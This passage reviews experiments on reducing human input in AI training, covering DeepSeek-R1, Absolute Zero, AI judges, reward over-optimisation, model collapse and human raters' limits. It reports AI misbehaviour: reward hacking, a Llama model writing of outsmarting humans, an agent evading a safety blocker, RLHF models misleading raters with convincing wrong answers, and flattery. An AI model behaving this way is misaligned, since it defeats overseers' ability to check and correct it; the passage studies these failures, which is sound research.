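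People also chose the problems. The company's data for reinforcement learning on reasoning included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some generated by software. The developers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically, so the checker's limits shaped their judgement about what the model should learn.

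### The human guidance that DeepSeek put back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, mostly Chinese and English. The reward did not penalize this, since a boxed answer is right or wrong whatever language the reasoning is in. DeepSeek reintroduced examples when training DeepSeek-R1, the version it meant people to use.

The developers collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero answer them, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more, using these as examples, and people checked its work. The developers trained the base model to imitate the results before starting RL. During RL, they also rewarded it for keeping to one language. Guo and colleagues tested that reward on a smaller model and found that it made coding performance slightly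 worse and left mathematics about the same. They kept it because people prefer readable output.

They present the change mainly as a matter of user experience. Users respond well to first-person reasoning, so the company adopted it, while acknowledging that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The model then went through two more stages. In the first, it was trained on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning that an earlier version had produced and the developers had filtered for correctness. The second was a final round of RL that covered everyday requests as well as reasoning and used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), such rewards were feasible only at the end, once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. Even so, Guo and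 colleagues saw performance on programming contests fall in a run where the helpfulness reward was still rising, which is an instance of over-optimisation.

The revised paper gives scores for each stage, in per cent.

| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating the edited examples | After RL on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
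| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical coding tasks) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

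The first two columns compare a model that had been through long RL with one that had only imitated examples, so the drop between them does not prove that human guidance does harm. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. The third column allows a fairer comparison with R1-Zero, since both models had been through RL on reasoning. R1-Zero is still ahead on mathematics and science, by 14 points on the Chinese olympiad, and well behind on programming and on following instructions. Even the finished R1 never caught up on the olympiad and the science questions. The olympiad result deserves some weight because the contest took place after DeepSeek had finished collecting the base model's training text, though a single contest has few problems.

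The comparison is also weaker evidence about human reasoning than it seems, because the examples were R1-Zero's own solutions in a more readable form. The experiment therefore tested the effect of human presentation. DeepSeek did not report training the same model on solutions people had worked out themselves, whereas DeepMind had run the equivalent test with Go.

For a coding assistant, the practical tasks matter more than the olympiad. R1-Zero completed 12% of them, and the finished model completed 53%. Much of the gain came when Guo and colleagues added examples of software engineering and other everyday work. They had not used RL extensively on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. They concluded that RL can surpass people on any task that has a reliable checker. For tasks without one, such as writing, they used human annotation to create examples and ran RL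 for only a few hundred steps.

Developers have largely followed R1 rather than R1-Zero. Cursor's Composer 2 and Amazon's Rufus-Air, both from 2026, learned from examples before RL began.

### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero still needed people to supply questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed those as well. Its model writes programming puzzles and solves them, and an ordinary Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checks its work.

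Every puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one part from the others, by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. In the last case, it sees only half of the pairs, and Python tests its program on all of them. The process can start from a single program that returns whatever it receives.

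Zhao and colleagues reward the model for setting puzzles that it solves only some of the time, because it might otherwise set puzzles that are too easy or impossible. The model tries each puzzle several times, and the reward for setting it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. If s is 0 or 1, the reward is zero. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a puzzle the model solves once and 0.125 for one it solves seven times.

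A model with 7 billion parameters, trained without any outside problems, scored 50.4 on average across coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2 before training. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. The tests did not closely resemble the puzzles used in training, so the model had learned something general.

The details give less support to the idea that human problems hold models back. In the headline comparison, the self-taught model started from a model specialised in code, while its rival started from a general one. When Zhao and colleagues started from the same general model, their self-taught model scored 46.8 and the rival scored 48.6. With Meta's Llama 3.1 as the starting model, training on self-set puzzles raised the average by 3.2 points, and training on human-selected mathematics problems raised it by 4.5. On mathematics alone, the best model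 trained on human-selected problems scored 45.8, and the best self-taught model with 7 billion parameters scored 39.1. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot without human problems, but not that it improves more without them.

Training the model to set better puzzles also made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve puzzles, not to set them, the average score fell by 1.4 points. People had already made most of the decisions about what a puzzle could be. They chose Python, the three kinds of puzzle, the reward formula and a list of forbidden software packages that might damage the computer.

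The Llama version also produced some worrying reasoning, in which it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". It is weak evidence about what the model will do, since models trained on human writing can reproduce many kinds of sentiment. But Python checks only whether the answer is right, so the remark could not have affected the score, and people found it by reading the output. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the need for people to select tasks but still requires oversight, and they say they did not address how to manage such systems safely.

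Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) later applied the same idea to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A single model inserted bugs into existing programs, defined them with tests, and then repaired them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, rose by 10.4 points, and it stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written fault reports and tests throughout the run. This is better evidence than Absolute Zero that human-written tasks can be a limitation, because the task is closer to actual work and both versions had the same starting point. However, humans still wrote the programs in which the model planted its bugs, and passing tests is only part of what makes a repair good.

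### AI feedback in place of human ratings

Programs can check sums and run tests, but developers use AI feedback to judge qualities that programs cannot check, such as whether a reply is rude.

In their 2022 Constitutional AI experiment, Bai and colleagues combined about 183,000 AI comparisons about harm with 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness. Contractors then talked to the finished systems and chose the answers they preferred. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the system trained partly on AI judgements less harmful than one trained only on human judgements. When trained for too long, the system began to lecture users and add stock phrases of reassurance to its answers.

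In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback more directly. They trained models to summarise online posts and hold conversations, once using people's judgements of which output was better and once using an AI's.

1. The researchers wrote instructions for an existing language model that explained what makes a good summary, then gave it a post and two summaries.
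2. They read off the probability the judge assigned to each summary being the better one.
3. They swapped the order of the summaries, asked again and averaged the results, because the order affects the judge's choice. If it preferred a summary with probability 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, they recorded 0.7.
4. They fitted a reward model to these probabilities and ran RL against it, as in RLHF.

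People then compared the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, and those from the model trained with human feedback 73% of the time, a difference too small to be meaningful. When they compared the two trained models' summaries directly, they preferred each half the time. On requests that could lead to harmful replies, they rated 88% of the answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI judgement cost about a tenth as much as a human one.

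These results are from 2022 and 2023, and the models are long out of date, but the experiments are still informative because people judged the outcome. Most of the experiments with automatic checkers measured whether a model could solve problems. These measured whether it behaved as people wanted, and AI feedback did as well as human feedback or better. However, the tasks were easy for people to judge, since anyone can read a short summary and say whether it is good. The experiments did not test how AI feedback compares when the output is a large program that a rater could not assess in an afternoon.

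Both experiments still relied on people. Someone wrote the principles or instructions, and the starting models had learned from human writing. An AI judge that agrees with people about summaries has presumably learned their preferences from that writing, so the method reuses human judgement more than it removes it.

AI judging has since become routine. Lee and colleagues found that using the judge's scores directly during RL worked better than training a reward model first, and Nemotron-Cascade 2's developers graded code repairs this way. For the final R1, DeepSeek instructed its judge to write its own answer before comparing two others, and to correct any mistakes it found.

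### Do AI judges favour answers like their own?

The main objection to training on a model's judgements is that the model may give higher ratings to answers that resemble what it would have written. If it does, the training could spread its habits and leave its mistakes uncorrected.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared AI judges' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and an early version of Claude favoured itself by about 25 points. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish whether AI judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, slightly more often than people agreed with one another.

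Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, looked for a cause of models' preference for their own writing. They asked models to tell their own summaries from those by other models and people, then trained some of the models to do this better. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that a model rates text higher than people do when it finds the text predictable, whoever wrote it, and it usually finds its own text predictable.

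A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answers were correct. Stronger models did prefer their own answers, but mostly when those answers were correct. When a strong model was wrong, it often still preferred its own answer, though less so if it reasoned at length before judging.

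A judge's bias can change what the model learns only if it favours some attempts in a group over others. During RL, all the attempts in a group come from the same model, and the software subtracts their average score, so a bonus the judge adds equally to every attempt cancels out. Suppose two repairs of the same fault are equally good, but the judge prefers the one in its own style 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to its choices will score that repair about 0.4 higher, and RL will push the assistant towards that style without improving the code.

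Developers can reduce this by using a judge from a different model family, giving the judge a correct answer for comparison, or averaging several judges. DeepSeek provided a reference answer when it used its own model to judge whether solutions were correct. None of these remedies helps with an error that all the available models share. If every model misses a security hole, for example, finding it takes a person or a program that can detect what the models miss.

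### The human roles that remained

The experiments removed different things, so "training without humans" describes none of them exactly.

| Experiment | Human role removed | What people still did | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Supplying examples | Chose the game and the learning method | Capability, which in Go is also the intended goal |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Supplying worked solutions; judging outputs | Chose the problems, the checker and the reward rules | Mostly capability |
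| DeepSeek-R1 | Judging most individual outputs | Edited and verified examples; chose the problems and the AI judge's instructions | Capability, and how well it suited users |
| Absolute Zero | Supplying examples and problems; judging outputs | Chose the checker, the kinds of puzzle and the reward formula | Capability |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Supplying fault reports and tests; judging outputs | Wrote the original software; chose the rules for valid bugs | Capability |
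| Constitutional AI | Judging harmfulness | Wrote the principles; judged helpfulness | Conformity with the intended goal, as contractors saw it |
| RLAIF | Judging outputs | Wrote the judge's instructions; supplied the posts and earlier examples | Conformity with the intended goal, on short tasks |

These experiments support the premise that automated training can raise a model's score without human examples or ratings, at least where a program can check the answer or an AI judge can predict what people like. In every experiment, people still chose the goal, examined the results and could have stopped the run, so none of them tested what happens when nobody examines the results.

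How far these results generalise depends on how success was measured. R1-Zero did well on the AIME, which is good evidence that it can do mathematics, but it scored only 47% on a test of following instructions, which is better evidence of whether it does what its developers want. DeepSeek's figure for open-ended requests falls somewhere between the two as evidence, because GPT-4 judged the answers. Humans do the judging on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. R1 shared first place there in January 2025, in a ranking that adjusts for style.

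The two faults that researchers noticed by reading the output also differ in how easily a program could detect them. Once DeepSeek's staff decided that mixed languages were a fault, a program could measure the mixing and a reward could discourage it. Nobody has a comparable program to detect remarks like the Llama model's about outsmarting people, and training against such remarks might only teach a model to leave them out.

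## Experiments that varied how long human input continued

AlphaGo Zero never trained on human examples. Developers of language models more often start with human input and stop collecting it later, because a reward model fitted to earlier ratings can keep scoring answers at very little cost. The risk is that the ratings become outdated as the language model changes. Researchers have measured this risk by stopping human input early in some training runs and renewing it in others.

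### Comparisons collected early or throughout

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The software fitted a reward predictor to these choices while the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

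The researchers asked for many comparisons at the start and then reduced the rate in inverse proportion to the time trained. Each doubling of the training time therefore added roughly the same number of new comparisons. They wanted a predictor that was good from the beginning but could still adapt as the agent improved and got into new situations.

To find out whether the later comparisons mattered, the researchers trained other agents on the same total number of comparisons, 700 for the robots and 5,500 for most of the Atari games, but collected them all at the beginning. These agents did poorly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the predictor had captured only part of the goal. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips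 probably showed many lost points and few winning shots.

In these tests, a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher game score. This isolates the effect of timing, because fatigue and shifting standards could not affect the program's choices. It also means that the late comparisons did not have to come from a person, as long as they were accurate and covered what the agent was doing by then.

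Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage. Because labour was such a large part of the cost, developers had a financial reason to stop asking for comparisons early.

### The over-optimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model trains for a long time against a reward model that nobody updates. They needed far more human ratings than they could afford, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true scores. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, trained a version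 of GPT-3 against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

Both scores rose at first. Later the smaller model's score went on rising while the gold score fell. For RL, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's choice of words has moved from the starting model's. The number α sets how much early training raises the true score, and β sets how fast further training reduces that gain. The starting model has a score of zero.

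Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 1 and β is 0.4.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

The true score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, which is 1.5 here, so d is about 4.5. It returns to zero where ln d = α/β, at a d of about 12.2. The second distance is about 2.7 times the first, whatever the values of α and β. A team that watched only the reward model's score would not notice passing either distance.

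Larger reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to a distance of 10.3 and raises it to 3.1. More comparisons also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a large improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none.

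Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of extra comparisons as neatly as the effect of size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no explicit law for the effect of extra comparisons. Their work therefore gives developers no formula for how many ratings are enough.

In these experiments, the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true score the model could reach at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

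The evidence that the true score rises and then falls is good, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows d(α − βd) when a developer picks the best of n answers instead of using RL. They derived this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it with up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score and found that the formula for RL fitted well, but that a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

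The main limitation is that the gold model leaves out the gap between what people approve and what they want, as when a contractor approves a repair that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They advised caution in applying the formula to systems that could, and that warning matters more today than it did in 2022.

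### Fresh comparisons in rounds

The formula also gives a prediction about fresh ratings. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model to new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true score becomes:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain from the extra rounds is βd ln k. In the example, the improvement from a single reward model has fallen to zero at a distance of 12.2. At that distance, two rounds would give a true score of 3.4, four would give 6.8 and eight would give 10.1. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became very short, but left testing this to others.

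Their analysis also identifies an error that new ratings would not correct. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a repair plus random noise, and the variance of quality is three times that of the noise. A repair that scores 4 points above the mean is then, on average, only 3 points better than the mean. A new reward model of the same kind would be equally noisy, so the shortfall would remain. In the formula, this shortfall is part of α, which the extra rounds do not change.

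Fresh ratings can correct the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers. If longer explanations were usually better in the original comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores to longer explanations without limit, and RL will then produce explanations longer than any the raters saw. Raters who see the new explanations can mark them down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in the true score to mistakes like this one.

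Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, also using a large reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater chose between them. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained the language model against it. With a single round, the true score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at high divergences, provided each round of RL restarted from the original model.

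Part of this improvement came from using new comparisons, not just more of them. In one version, the researchers threw away the old comparisons each round, so the last reward model learned from no more data than the first, but this still prevented the drop. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked even better. Most versions gained little after the third round, and none eliminated over-optimisation.

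The results depended heavily on which model each round started from. Retraining the original model with the improved reward model worked best. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model, the new comparisons could not repair the damage, and the average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averaging the parameters of the earlier and later models gave steady progress but did not fix the worst runs.

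A company that waits for visible problems before it pays for new ratings may therefore also have to discard some of its training. The models in this experiment were very small by current standards. Wolf and colleagues also found that some of the weaker methods caught up with the stronger ones when given a larger reward model. It is still unclear how many rounds are worthwhile for a commercial assistant.

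### Models that reward agreement with themselves

Some researchers have removed the outside judge altogether. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. The software treated the most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched it.

Suppose the right answer is 15, but 14 of the 32 attempts answer 12, 10 answer 15, and the other 8 give various other answers. The average reward is 14/32, or about 0.44. Each attempt that answered 12 gets a weight of +0.56, and each that answered 15 gets −0.44, so training makes the mistake more common. The method works only while the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, which is generally true of a model that already knows some mathematics.

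The training worked very well for a time. The researchers used three sets of training problems and tested the model on mathematics competitions it had not trained on. Its peak accuracy was about double the starting model's. With two of the training sets, it matched the best accuracy of a model trained with the real answers.

The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 problems and was harder. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of what training with the real answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose sharply. The researchers read the output and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because all 32 answers are identical. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets when training went through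 the problems more than twice.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their real answers, and used them to decide when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so this small sample was a good guide to the others.
- They had the original model vote on every problem once, before training, and kept those answers fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the original method.
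- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. The collapse did not occur even after three passes, and accuracy was close to that of training with real answers on the whole set.

Neither remedy needs outside answers during training. The model itself produced the fixed answers, and one way of choosing the easy problems was to take those on which its attempts agreed most. But the researchers needed competition problems with known answers to tell that the remedies worked. Without any known answers, a developer would see the reward rise in both successful and failed runs.

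The collapse did show in other ways. The model's distance from its starting point jumped just as accuracy began to fall, and anyone who read a page of the output would have noticed the problem. A subtler failure, such as consistently using a wrong method on one kind of problem, might show neither sign.

Absolute Zero, which also had no human answers, avoided this trap because Python judged its solutions.

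### Training on the output of earlier models

Human examples can also run out or become diluted. AI models now write part of the text on the web, and later models learn from it. Models can get worse when each generation learns from the output of the last, a decline researchers call model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported it in 2023 in language models and other systems.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) note that each generation in those experiments learned from its predecessor's output and that the amount of data never grew. They compared this setup with one in which new data is added to the old, as happens on the web. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the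 stories so far.

When models were trained only on the new stories, each generation was worse than the last at predicting real ones. By the eighth generation, a model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the original stories stayed in the training data, the models got no worse and sometimes improved. The size of the collection does not explain this, because quality still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers dropped the old stories but had the models write more each time.

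A simple mathematical case shows why. Take a model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, and let E be its error after the first fit. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is nE, because every generation adds its own noise to what it inherits. If the data accumulate, the error is:

E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

By generation i, the new data make up only 1/i of the whole, and their effect on the squared error shrinks to 1/i². After 100 generations, the error is 100E with replacement and about 1.63E with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64E, however many generations follow.

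Keeping the original data protected image models less completely. Models that generated faces still got slowly worse, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated. They describe theoretical work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which enough real data prevented collapse, but no amount of generated data could make up for having none.

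In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. This fixed collection, which the later models' own errors could not alter, protected those models without any person having to write it or add to it.

The protection is also narrower than the phrase "avoiding collapse" suggests, because the researchers measured how well each model predicted stories like the originals. A coding assistant could learn during RL to delete failing tests and still predict human-written programs as well as before. It also cannot learn from old data about a programming language that appeared later. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left it to future work to study what happens when people filter the generated material or add new real data in each generation.

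### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Ratings arrive after the agent has acted, which is too late if a single action can do serious harm. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues put a person between an agent and its game. The person watched every frame and replaced any dangerous action with a safe one before it took effect. Each replacement also gave the agent a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training alone.

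The researchers defined a catastrophe for each of three Atari games. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong, where the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and none in Space Invaders, where it had to avoid shooting its own defences. In Road Runner, where it had to survive the first level, deaths fell from 5 in every 1,000 frames to 1 in every 10,000.

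In an early attempt at Road Runner, the agent found a way around the Blocker. An agent can score more in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the harder second one. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked different from those in the Blocker's training examples, which is probably why the Blocker did not stop it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent.

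The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's labels for the 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate then fell by a factor of 20. The person's original judgements had been good enough for the agent's early behaviour but not for what it did after he had left.

Penalties alone did not prevent catastrophes. In each game, the researchers trained a comparison agent that lost points for a catastrophe but could still cause one, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because agents forgot what they had learned about the forbidden zone. Once an agent had mastered the game, it rarely met the zone, and its probability of choosing a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. Agents attempted forbidden moves less often only when the researchers switched off further learning. The protection therefore had to last as long as the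 training, though in Pong a program called the Blocker could provide it. The Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues calculated the human time needed to train a Blocker by multiplying the seconds a person takes over each observation, the number of observations for every dangerous one, and the number of dangerous examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous, so starting with such an agent would have raised the time to 110 days. They estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must explore many rooms to find all the ledges it could fall from.

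An automatic supervisor is thus harder to build for a system that already behaves well, because the person has few mistakes to label. The researchers suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person back only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. The second option saves time only if the program that decides when to call never misses a new danger. The researchers also made the task easier than most real ones by slowing the games and choosing catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment.

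Robotics researchers still use human intervention, but some now automate more of it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second agent to decide when to interrupt a robot, which correction to make and when to hand back control. Unlike the Blocker, this agent keeps learning while the robot learns. A person can still take over as a safety backup.

### Which input has to continue

Original examples are the easiest kind of human input to stop collecting. A developer who keeps the existing ones in the training mixture gets most of the protection against model collapse, and needs new ones only when the assistant must learn something the old ones do not contain.

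Ratings have to continue for as long as RL is changing the model and a learned reward model provides the score. They can become less frequent, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' schedule, but they have to cover the model's latest behaviour. A company that fitted its reward model to repairs from January would need raters to look at repairs from June, particularly the highest-scoring ones, because over-optimisation shows up there first. If a program checks the repairs, the company needs ratings only for other qualities, such as readability.

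Independent checking is the input that is riskiest for a developer to stop, and it can require little data. Shafayat and colleagues needed only about 174 problems with known answers, which had no influence on the rewards, to choose a stopping point. That number was enough for one model, one subject and a sudden collapse. Detecting a fault that affects one repair in a thousand would take far more, since a random sample of 174 repairs would miss it about 84% of the time.

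It is harder to say whether a person must do the checking. In most of these experiments, the continuing feedback came from a game score, an answer key or a large reward model. The researchers had defined that feedback as the truth, so it could not be wrong, and the results therefore don't show that people are unnecessary. A company training a coding assistant has no such infallible measure of what its users want. It can use an AI model to rate the June repairs, but that model's ratings may be out of date for the same reason as the reward model's. The company can find this out only by comparing some of the ratings with a source it has better reason to trust.

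That source can be a program for a sum or a failing test, but for the intended goal it is eventually a person. That person may need to examine only a small sample, but has to keep doing so as the model changes. The simulated raters in these experiments never misjudged an answer because it was long, difficult or persuasive. Real raters make such mistakes, so the value of continued human checking depends on how well people can judge newer systems' work.

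## Experiments on how well people judge AI outputs

People often misjudge AI outputs, and how often depends on how much time they have, what they already believe about the system, and whether its training rewarded it for winning approval. Their judgement is still worth collecting if their mistakes are random, because these mostly cancel out across many raters, but RL can exploit a weakness that raters share. Suppose each rater picks the better of two repairs 60% of the time and the raters err independently. A majority of 101 raters is then right about 98% of the time, so a developer can make up for weak judges by paying for more of them. But if 60% of raters pick whichever repair has the more confident summary, adding raters only makes the majority more likely to pick that repair, even when it is the worse one.

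### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In the widely cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF exploits raters. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even at the time, and asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF without telling them which version had written each one.

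In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

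For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another that imitated votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. Raters in a trial run had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
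|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers themselves barely became more accurate. Raters in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random. The programming raters still made an effort, spending slightly longer on the later programs and writing slightly more tests for them. But after RLHF, the model's wrong programs were more tangled and harder to read, so raters relied on their own three to five tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3%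 of the full set.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model saw it, so for most questions the model could only guess. The reward models did not see the passage. When Chandna and colleagues gave the whole passage to both the language model and the reward models, and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, real accuracy rose along with the reward. The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that hurried raters cannot check a long passage either.

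The challenge weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, though Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. It does not change the finding that raters with the full passage and three minutes approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. A developer whose training contained a similar bug therefore could not count on raters to reveal it.

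Later work has found a similar pattern in how models write. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language increased. On political questions, weasel words became about 9.8% more common. That figure measures wording, not whether anyone believed something false. The best-known commercial case is the flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

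### Checking a system that is usually right

Raters can also make mistakes when nobody has trained a system to persuade them. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned an AI model about the problem, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. It had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. With the model's help, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

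People made the result worse by introducing more errors than they corrected. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, which raised their score by about 9 points compared with accepting all its answers. Their total of 71% implies that they were wrong on about 18% of the questions it had got right, which lowered their score by about 13 points. At the same rates, people checking a model that was right 95% of the time would gain about 2 points and lose about 17. Real reviewers would probably defer more to a better model, but then they would also catch fewer of its mistakes.

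Some participants found errors through good questioning. In 40 of the 72 cases, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

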